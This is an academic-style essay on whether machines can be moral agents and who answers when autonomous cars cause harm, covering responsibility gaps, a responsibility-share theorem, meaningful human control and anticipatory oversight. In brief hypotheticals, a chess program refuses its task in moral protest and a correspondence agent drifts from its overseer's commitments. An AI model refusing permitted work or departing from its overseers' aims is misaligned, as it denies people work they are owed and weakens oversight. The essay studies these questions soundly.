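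Suppose a future car has moral concepts and acts intentionally, but has little grasp of why it is wrong to hurt people. It steers close to a pedestrian to save a few seconds, and hits him. On Semler's view, the car itself could have acted wrongly, even though blaming it would be as misplaced as fully blaming a child. Today's cars have not reached that point, so when one injures someone, the people who built or deployed it may have done wrong, but the car has not. Semler makes the same point about a giraffe that takes money from a bank. The giraffe cannot steal because it has no concept of stealing, but the manager who put it in charge of security did wrong.

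Making cars more moral by degrees could therefore lead to wrongs for which nobody is fully responsible, which Semler regards as the genuine kind of responsibility gap. A car with moral concepts but little understanding could commit such wrongs, whereas a simpler car could not, although people could still dispute who was to blame for the harm it did.

### Companies that feel nothing

If companies are moral agents, then moral agents without consciousness already exist. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that companies can be moral agents even by Immanuel Kant's standards, and considers three increasingly demanding versions of those standards. In the first, an agent acts on principles that everyone could adopt and treats humanity as an end in itself. In the second, it also gives itself those principles and acts out of respect for the moral law. In the third, it also draws,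 as far as necessary, on information and insights that come from empathy. Hess concludes that a company can meet all three without being conscious. Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, had already argued that a company can be a moral agent without being a person entitled to the rights of human beings.

A company's empathy presumably comes from the people who work there. When a carmaker is considering a recall, for example, employees who have spoken to drivers injured by faulty brakes can describe what those drivers suffered, and this may change the company's decision. Semler recognises that people who think moral agency requires consciousness can appeal to this, since a company is not conscious but its members are. Companies are therefore some evidence that a moral agent need not have feelings of its own, but not that moral agency could exist where nobody feels anything.

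A car's decisions might reflect its engineers' feelings, much as a company's can reflect its employees'. The engineers who choose the car's scale for injury severity have presumably all been hurt at some time, and this may affect how bad they think a broken leg is. But they apply that experience months before a cyclist swerves, while a company's employees can object before the decision is final.

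A company with no people in it, where software did every job, would be a better test. If it poisoned a river to save money, and it still seemed natural to say that the company had acted wrongly, the example of companies would support Semler's position much better than it does now.

### What would count as evidence

Véliz and Semler would agree that the car in the cyclist example is not a moral agent, Véliz because it feels nothing and Semler because it lacks moral concepts and understanding. They would disagree about a machine that felt nothing but could discuss morality as well as a thoughtful adult and acted on its conclusions.

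Véliz would want evidence that that machine could feel before accepting it as a moral agent, and places the burden of proof on whoever claims that it can. Good behaviour would not be enough, since moral zombies behave just as people do. A humanlike body might help, because Véliz thinks that racing hearts and sweating contribute to how people feel. Refusing to work might also be some evidence. Véliz says that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least shut itself off in protest, if it were able to act against its programming.

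Semler would look for the four capacities in situations that differed from the machine's training data. The machine would have to notice moral considerations without being prompted, and act differently when those considerations changed. A convincing essay on ethics would prove little, because language models are trained on many such essays. Someone could seriously challenge Semler's view about consciousness by explaining which part of moral understanding depends on feeling and why nothing else could take the place of feeling.

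No experiment could settle the dispute in its most extreme case. Semler imagines a zombie that harms someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim, but does not know what being hurt feels like. Semler sees no good reason to deny that the zombie is responsible. Véliz would deny it, even if the two agreed about everything the zombie did and said. Véliz also warns that treating machines as moral agents would let their makers escape responsibility. This is a good reason to describe machines carefully, but it is not evidence about what the zombie understands.

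### Handing over a decision

Even if a machine could decide as well as a person, it might be wrong to let it. Semler's thesis describes Camilla, an executive who must dismiss one of two employees and whose company lets her delegate the choice. She could flip a coin, which would be unreliable, or ask her assistant manager, who would be reliable and is a moral agent. She could also use an AI system, which Semler stipulates would be reliable and able to give reasons for its choice. Semler still thinks it would be wrong to use the system, because doing so would turn what ought to be a moral action into mere behaviour.

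Semler also thinks that a machine without consciousness would be unsuited to some moral decisions even if it were a full moral agent. If so, someone who objects to robot judges has to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing, and cannot simply say that the robot is not a moral agent. One possible answer is that a person facing prison deserves to be heard by someone who can imagine what it is like to lose years of one's life.

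That answer does not apply easily to braking. The cyclist has no time for a hearing, and he mainly needs the driver, human or machine, not to hit him. A human driver would probably have no time to deliberate either. If part of the process ought to be somebody's moral action, the best candidate is the choice of how much each person's safety should count, which people still make when they design the car.

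## Who answers when the system causes harm

If the car is not a moral agent, the blame for injuring the cyclist has to fall on people or on nobody. Which people depends on how the injury came about. Suppose the car hits him and breaks his leg in each of these cases:

- A known defect: the company's tests had shown that the cameras sometimes miss cyclists in low sun. It released the car anyway, and the car never registered him.
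- A learned delay: the software keeps learning while it drives. After months on this street, it had learned that cyclists who swerve around a certain drain nearly always swing back, so it waited half a second before braking. Nobody had written such a rule or thought of testing for one.
- A car that worked as designed: the software saw the cyclist and braked at once, because its rule was to minimise total risk. That left him with nearly all of the risk.

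### Machines that keep learning

The argument that nobody may be responsible for such an injury goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from how people already assign responsibility for machines. The operator learns what a machine will do from the manufacturer's manual or from common knowledge, and this gives her control over it. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible and society accepts the loss, as when a NASA technician steering a Mars vehicle by slow radio signals loses it in a hole during a sandstorm.

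The argument about learning machines can be set out like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use acts partly on what it has learned since it left the factory.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does as a result.
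4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but not how the lifts will behave on a particular afternoon.

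The learned delay is a case of this kind, but the camera defect is not, because the company knew about it and could have kept the car off the road.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The company could not predict that the car would wait at the drain, but it knew the software would form habits nobody had checked. It could have released only versions that do not learn during use, and tested each one first. Matthias replies to such suggestions that some tasks require learning during operation. That may be true of lifts that must adapt to a week-long conference, but it is less obvious for cars, since engineers can retrain the software on the fleet's recordings and test it before an update.

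Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that this one will. But the company is responsible for taking a risk if it knows roughly how large the risk is.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

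The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less they control it, much as parents do not control children who have left home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.

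The machine's lack of interests matters to Sparrow's argument only when he considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. Someone can be morally responsible only if they can be punished or rewarded. Punishment requires suffering, and a being without interests cannot suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered. Sparrow adds that if a punished robot turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. On this view, a machine that could be responsible would also have moral standing, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier.

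Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because an army owes its enemies and their families someone who can be held responsible for each death.

But a responsibility gap requires a machine that not only lacks interests but is also independent enough to break the link between its actions and the people behind it. An exploding candle has no interests, yet its manufacturer is still responsible. Sparrow compares sufficiently independent machines to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible. He thought the weapons of 2007 were well below this level of independence. If anyone is responsible for what a simpler machine does, it is whoever put it where it could do harm. A car that applies supplied principles seems to belong with the simpler machines, and even the car that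 learned to wait at the drain did not choose a new goal.

The claim about punishment can also be disputed. Punishment can aim to deter others or prevent a repetition, and neither aim clearly requires suffering. Engineers can retrain a car, and a fine can change what a company does even though the company feels nothing. If List is right that some companies can be responsible, then responsibility does not require the capacity to suffer. But the car would still not be responsible, because it cannot understand or respond to criticism.

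### The wish to punish somebody

When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the driver causes the injury, deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to jail. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that robots can separate these roles. Strict liability or social insurance could still provide compensation. But psychological research suggests that people also want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, and when a robot causes the harm, there may be no one who deserves to be punished. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

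A person deserves this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. The programmers of a machine that behaves unexpectedly may not meet any of these conditions. If dozens of them worked on it, each may deserve only a small part of the blame, far less than the harm seems to call for.

The executives who knew about the defective cameras were arguably reckless, so that defect leaves no retribution gap. The learned delay may well leave one if the company tested carefully and still missed it.

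Danaher accepts that someone who believes in retribution need not see a gap when a machine causes harm and no human is to blame, because nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. The danger is that people will punish someone who does not deserve it. The person assigned to watch a self-driving car is an obvious scapegoat. People might also blame the machine. Danaher cites a study in which people blamed a delivery robot more if it was more autonomous, and less if it explained what it was doing. He worries that companies could design robots to attract blame that the companies themselves deserve.

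### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only part of what can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, which could look like this in the case of driving:

| Gap | What is missing | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The carmaker, the software supplier and the licensing agency all contributed to a crash, but each has a good excuse |
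| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | An engineer visits the cyclist in hospital but cannot tell him why the car waited |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions | A city approves a fleet using a contractor's risk software, and the contractor will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of what one ought to prevent, or the ability or motivation to prevent it | A manager judges updates only by journey times and thinks cyclists' safety is another team's job |

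Machine learning can make these gaps worse, but it is not their only cause. Large organisations already had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that better technical explanations or new liability rules would be enough. They propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, for meaningful human control.

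The distinction is useful because the gaps need different remedies. If the car worked as designed, the engineers could explain exactly why it braked. If the cyclist still gets no explanation, the company may be treating its rules as trade secrets, and it could close the gap by publishing them. Publishing the code would do much less to explain the learned delay. If a manager ignored the camera tests because safety was not her job, the failure of active responsibility came before the crash, and she may be to blame for it.

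### An adult, a child and a bank robbery

Nyholm thinks self-driving cars are not independent enough to create the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. In his example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. Most people would still hold the adult responsible. Similarly, people start, supervise and manage what a car does. Nyholm says there might be a gap if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, but engineers and officers put actual robots there.

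It can still be hard to tell which of the people involved is most responsible. Nyholm suggests asking:

- Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is better placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad terms?

Responsibility also depends on who owns the system and what role each person plays. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and may be able to stop the ride, but most of the responsibility falls on the company. If a private individual owns the car, responsibility is more divided, because the owner decides where it goes and the manufacturer largely decides how it gets there. Companies have also differed in how much responsibility they accept. In 2016, Google accepted some responsibility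 after one of its cars hit a bus. After a fatal crash the same year, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible".

The bank robbery example shows who is in charge, but it does not settle who deserves blame. The adult intends the robbery, whereas the company did not intend to injure the cyclist or expect the learned delay. Nyholm has a better argument for the cyclist case. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that she cannot predict, its unpredictability does not excuse her. The company would then be responsible for taking the risk, and its blame would depend on how large the risk was and what the company had done to reduce it.

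Applying Nyholm's questions to the case of the known defect also places responsibility on the company. If the car worked as designed, the important question is whose preferences it followed. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of machines they could neither stop nor update.

### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash could discourage them from developing cars that would save lives. They would still hold a manufacturer liable for a known defect, as with the Pinto, which they say Ford sold despite knowing about its major safety defects.

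For other crashes, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that all users of automated cars share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. Everyone who uses such a car exposes other people to a similar risk, so a user whose car hits a cyclist did nothing that the others did not do, and was just unlucky. The users would be responsible for taking part in a risky practice, but they would not be to blame.

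Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject blaming the unlucky user. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks that a slightly careless driver who kills a child deserves much more blame than if no child had been there, but that bad luck makes no moral difference if the driver is entirely without fault. They reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because driving always puts others at risk. They also find it absurd that the slightest fault should make luck matter a great deal when it otherwise wouldn't matter at all.

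Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's general tax on users would pay for the cyclist's treatment whether the car had learned to wait or had worked as designed. But he would not find out from it why he was hit, and Nyholm expects many people who want someone punished to find such a tax insufficient. It also charges users for the company's decisions. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that manufacturers need some liability as an incentive to improve their cars.

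The case for protecting manufacturers also depends on who benefits. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that automated cars might halve 32,000 annual road deaths by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that what matters is each person's risk before any accident happens. A safety feature can be in everyone's interest even if it occasionally kills someone. They acknowledge that this answer fails if the cars increase the risk for an identifiable group. Cyclists could be such a group if the software reduced the total risk by shifting more of it onto them.

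### Whether a gap is a problem

Some philosophers accept that there will be gaps in responsibility but think they matter little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think society can accept this if the technology reduces overall risk and the risk to each person is as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. In the case of the learned delay, nobody can say whether the company was careful enough without deciding how much testing it should have done.

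Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, report that Königs doubts responsibility gaps are a genuine problem and that Tigard proposes a forward-looking "corrective responsibility". If the company pays for the cyclist's treatment and retrains the fleet so that no car waits at the drain again, there may be little to worry about. The same response to the known defect would be too lenient, because the executives knew about the danger before anyone was hurt.

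### A crash without a mistake

Matthias also discusses a machine that works as its designers intended, diagnosing lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, so some healthy people will be told they have cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for these errors if people knew the system's limitations beforehand, because the programmer did the best he could.

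This conclusion does not follow from the argument about control. The programmer could not predict which patients would get a false alarm, but he knew that some would and chose a design that made false alarms more likely. He can justify that choice because missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, but he cannot use the excuse that he was unable to know about or prevent the false alarms. Even if he deserves no blame, he is still the right person to ask why he chose that design.

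The same is true when the car works as designed. Its engineers could not know that this cyclist would swerve, but they could have run similar scenes through the planner and seen what would happen to people in his position under the rule. He can reasonably ask why they did not choose a rule that would have made the car steer away. If they have a good answer, such as the danger to the pedestrian, nobody deserves blame, and the lack of a culprit is not a gap in responsibility. If they had chosen the rule to protect paying passengers, he could blame them.

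The philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposes answerability without fault, which fits this case well. The company would owe the cyclist an explanation even if it had done nothing wrong. With the learned delay, the company could at least find out what the software had learned and tell him. Answerability would not be enough for the known defect, because the company was also at fault.

Answerability could become a mere formality if companies employed someone to apologise for decisions she had no part in. The explanation should come from people who chose the rule or can change it. Regulators who approved the rule may owe one too.

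### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga use mathematics to argue that a gap is sometimes unavoidable. They consider groups of people and AI systems that act together, and imagine dividing the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They want every division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: nobody gets a share unless their action affected the outcome.
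- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member of the group gets more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1, so no responsibility is left over.

The theorem is that no division satisfies all four axioms if the group includes a feedback loop between people and machines and the machines are autonomous enough. To measure a machine's autonomy, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let Λ be the lowest result for any machine in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of *n* members then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 if:

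Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

With three members and a Λ of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth is left over. Audits cannot change this unless they make the machines less autonomous. The proof does not need the non-vacuity axiom.

A vehicle fleet is unlikely to be autonomous enough for the theorem to apply. For a loop of one car and one supervisor, the threshold is 0.5. To exceed it, more than half of the car's actions would have to be ones the supervisor would not approve. The threshold is higher for larger loops.

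The theorem also allows machines to have shares of responsibility. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, the loop consists of one physician and two AI systems. Λ is 0.175, well below the threshold of 0.667, so they conclude that a legitimate division exists. But the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, and the software must bear the rest. If software cannot be responsible, the axioms already leave a gap in this example.

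The axioms are questionable. Completeness excludes accidents for which nobody is responsible, such as the loss of Matthias's Mars vehicle. The foreseeability axiom implies that a driver who knowingly takes a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit them, can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. It also makes a company's share depend on how one describes the outcome. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance on each trip, the company cannot predict when it will happen, but it can be almost certain that it will happen at least once in ten million trips.

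The model's structure also fits the cyclist case poorly. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be divided if there is no feedback loop between people and machines. The engineers are not in such a loop with the car in the seconds before the crash, since they see its recordings only later. The car and the cyclist do react to each other, but the theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, and the engineers affected this one when they chose the rule. The model takes as given how each machine selects its actions, so it does not count the decision to minimise total risk as anyone's action.

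## What it takes for humans to be in control

The engineers who programmed the car to minimise total risk may have been at home when it hit the cyclist. They might still have had more control over the car than a supervisor behind the wheel would have had, though many people would assume the opposite. The engineers knew the rule and could have changed it, whereas a supervisor might never have heard of it and might have had no time to act.

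The demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over machines comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no generally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a philosophical account of such control that also applies to cars.

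### Why presence is not enough

Someone can be present and able to influence part of a process, but not the part that matters most. She may also lack information or options, for example if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even a person whose choices make a difference may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

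Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds similar problems in rescue work with drone swarms. The operator sees a picture that software has already filtered, merged and ranked. If the software ranks a survivor low, the operator might never look at him, even though every decision is formally hers.

People can also have control from a distance. Some critics of autonomous weapons say a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures can control a weapon that later selects its own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control without being close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her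 staff could switch it off in time, and being ordered to consider all this would not make her able to do it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds well enough to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house, so the process fails to respond to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

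The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The system must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Similarly, a car that had learned to recognise cyclists by their bright jackets might brake for every cyclist in its tests and then miss one in a dark coat.

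Geisslinger and colleagues' risk planner tracks its engineers' reasons in a fairly simple way. If they decide that unequal risk matters more than they had thought, they can raise its weight, and the planner will sometimes select a different path. A network trained on human driving may have no such weight, so engineers would have to retrain it and test whether its behaviour had changed as they intended.

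The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The condition is meant to help prevent accidents as well as identify who is responsible for them. Someone who knows how a car can fail, and knows that she will have to answer for it, has both the means and a motive to prevent the failure.

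A system can meet the two conditions without being good. If a company deliberately made its cars protect paying passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and its engineers understood the effects and expected to answer for them, the cars would be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the same about a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

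### Three cars

Suppose a company is testing a car with a trained supervisor in the driver's seat. The car responds as soon as she touches the wheel or the brake, so it tracks some of her reasons. If the company has shown her where the car tends to fail, and she accepts that she will have to answer for missing a failure, the car plausibly meets the tracing condition too. But she must also be psychologically able to do the job, and only experiments can show whether people can watch a nearly faultless machine for hours.

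A driverless taxi is different if its remote staff can guide it around a closed road but could not brake for it in the second after a cyclist swerves. The staff have some control over its route, but its braking depends on rules that engineers and managers chose. The taxi can still meet both conditions if it responds to those people's reasons and one of them understands its limits and expects to answer for them.

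The danger is that knowledge and responsibility end up with different people. The engineers may know that the cameras miss cyclists in low sun, but assume that the operations staff will keep the taxis off the road then. The operations staff may accept that they are responsible for deciding when the taxis drive, but believe that the cameras work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it, and they consider it a responsibility gap.

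The split is also likely when an untrained private owner has to supervise a car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a manufacturer that knows the limits of its car, and perhaps of human attention, but shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car or his own ability to take over. Training might help, and so might a more modest name than "Autopilot".

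Users also have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what their role requires. For example, a pilot must do this with a collision avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must make such checks possible. A car owner cannot inspect a neural network, so the manufacturer has to explain plainly in which situations it fails.

Even an informed owner may stop feeling responsible after months without an incident. According to a proposition accompanying Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, owners supervise the car less well when the ride is comfortable.

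A driverless taxi could be under more meaningful human control than a private car whose owner has his hands on the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this kind of result because they think human control can increase even when humans do less of the driving.

### Braking now and arriving safely

Whether a car tracks its driver's reasons also depends on which reasons one considers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale according to how closely they bear on what the car does. Near reasons are simple intentions, such as to brake or steer right. More distant ones include plans, such as getting home, followed by the norms and values of a society. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through nearer ones. For example, a driver may turn right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

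A reason's place on this scale depends on its order among the reasons, not on how long the machine takes to respond. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, their reason for steering is a near one, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

After the fatal 2016 crash in which Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had not monitored it properly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the car was under the driver's control in a limited sense, because it responded to his near reasons. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But they argue that the car was not designed to respond to his broader intention to arrive safely. Before it missed the lorry, it had also failed to detect that he was in no position to intervene. He had not touched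 the controls for a long time, despite several warnings, and the car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

It is fair to blame the design for this, even though an ordinary car doesn't respond to its driver's wish to arrive safely either. The driver of an ordinary car acts on that wish herself by braking and steering. If a car encourages her to stop doing so, it should either brake and steer for her or check that she is still ready to. A camera that watches the driver and a rule for pulling over would help a lot, and neither requires the car to understand what safety is.

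Lawmakers and designers have distant reasons too. A white paper from the research institute SINTEF describes how these reasons influence a vehicle through legislation, the conditions it is designed to operate in, and settings such as a low maximum speed or a larger distance from other vehicles. Planners can also change the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot interact safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane where it never meets them.

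### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A car could ignore its passenger and still meet the condition by responding to the reasons of engineers or legislators. People who agree on the condition can therefore still disagree about whether a car meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves expected that a car would have to be able to obey every traffic rule, and sometimes unwritten conventions as well.

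Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about a case where these reasons conflict. A passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The other lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids the car to cross into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The passenger wants to overtake, the cyclist wants room, and the authority that painted the line wants everyone to stay in their lane.

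The experts named reasons they thought a car should consider, and the researchers sorted these into 13 categories, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort and the environment. Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake even if that meant crossing the line. They argued that following the cyclist would hold up traffic, which could increase emissions and create new risks, and that cyclists find it stressful to have a car close behind them. Experts cited safety both as a reason to stay back and as a reason to pass. Several predicted that the passenger would take control and overtake.

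Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first for an autonomous car. The car should obey the law by default, but may break a traffic rule if obeying it would defeat other important values and safety is fully maintained.

The interviews are limited evidence for this. The researchers asked what the people in the scene would do next, so only experts who volunteered a view said what the car should do. The researchers also asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker by importance, which bears more directly on whose reasons count, but they left those answers for later work. Still, the study shows that a good number of specialists do not regard traffic law as decisive.

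The condition that safety be fully maintained is also harder to meet than it sounds, because authorities often paint such lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to pass, so a lane that looks empty may not be. A company that programs thousands of cars to cross the line is also doing more than making an exception, as a single driver would, because it has in effect rewritten the rule. It would be better for lawmakers to write the exception. One expert said that British law already lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

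Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, rather than reasons that merely motivate people. A passenger's impatience, for example, may motivate him without justifying any risk to a cyclist. But on some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the cyclist's safety is equally a reason for the passenger, the engineer and the regulator, a car that tracks it is tracking a reason they all share, which does not help to show which of them is responsible.

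### Oversight before the car moves

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person's role can give them reasons that other people don't have. Everyone has a reason to want a cyclist to be safe, but the operator of a taxi also has a duty to guard against hitting him, which a passer-by does not have.

Their proposal is about AI agents in general, and their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines may be a sensible one to decline, but after a week it may have turned away mostly students, whom she is committed to supervising. If she approved every message herself, the agent would save her no time. If she only reviewed overall patterns, she might notice the problem too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to exercise much of her oversight before the agent acts, by writing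 a "normative agenda". For a taxi fleet, its four kinds of content might look like this:

- Purposes: take passengers where they want to go, but put safety before punctuality.
- Limits: stay off the pavement, and drive only on approved streets and in approved weather.
- Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle: for example, cyclists may swerve to avoid things that the sensors cannot see.
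- Conditions for handing back control: stop and contact the remote staff if the road is closed or the sensors disagree.

The cars then drive under the agenda, and people compare the driving records with the agenda and revise it. By inspecting the records, they could find the learned delay near the drain, which nobody would notice on a single trip. Handing back control works at a closed road, where the car can stop and wait, but it is useless when a cyclist swerves, so people have to settle that case in the agenda in advance.

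The proposal does not fit driving perfectly. Baum and colleagues restrict it to a single person who oversees one or more systems, and say it would need further work where the overseer is an institution or several people share the job. A taxi company is an institution, and several people there share the job. A private owner is a single overseer but wrote almost none of the rules the car follows.

The process can fail in four ways. "Operator" here means whoever sets the agenda, and "maker" whoever supplies the technology.

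| Failure | What goes wrong | Driving example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It permits driving in low sun, although tests showed that the cameras miss cyclists then | Operator |
| Translation | The system cannot take up the agenda in a usable form | The agenda says to give unsteady cyclists more room, but the planner accepts only one fixed distance | Maker |
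| Compliance | The system does not follow the agenda while running | The agenda says to brake at once, but the car has learned to wait near the drain | Maker |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the records with the agenda | The records show hundreds of late stops near the drain, but nobody reads them | Operator, or the maker if the records are unreadable |

More than one party may have to answer for the same crash. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, but Baum and colleagues think an operator and a maker can each be fully answerable. If none of the four failures occurred, the operator would not be at fault but would still owe the cyclist an explanation.

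The scheme is less helpful for the car that worked as designed. Whether its rule of minimising total risk was a specification failure depends on whether that rule was fair to the cyclist, and the scheme provides no way to judge that.

The proposal also requires technology that lets people express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, compare what the system did with that agenda, and revise it without retraining the whole system each time. A car that runs on a single large network would have trouble meeting the last requirement if its engineers could change how it treats cyclists only by retraining it. Baum and colleagues say that people should wait to deploy a high-risk system that cannot meet these requirements.

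### Control on paper and bad luck

An agenda and a stack of inspection reports could make a company look in control when it isn't. Longo similarly worries that audit trails and checklists in drone teams may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal does not prevent such pretence, and claim only that it makes it easier to detect.

The tracking condition suggests a way to detect it: change a rule in the agenda and see whether the cars drive differently. It would also be suspicious if a company had inspected its records for years without revising anything. Outsiders would need access to the company's cars and records to check either. Establishing tracing also requires finding out what the people involved understood. In simulator experiments for the dissertation, Suryana found that driving data could capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing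 "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone".

The other objection concerns luck. Suppose two companies take equal care over their agendas, but only one happens to think of cyclists who swerve around drains, and the other's car hits one. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal does not remove luck from responsibility. Responsibility now depends on whether the people who wrote the agenda happened to foresee the situation, rather than on whether the car happened to do well in it. The danger is that others will treat an unlucky omission as negligence.

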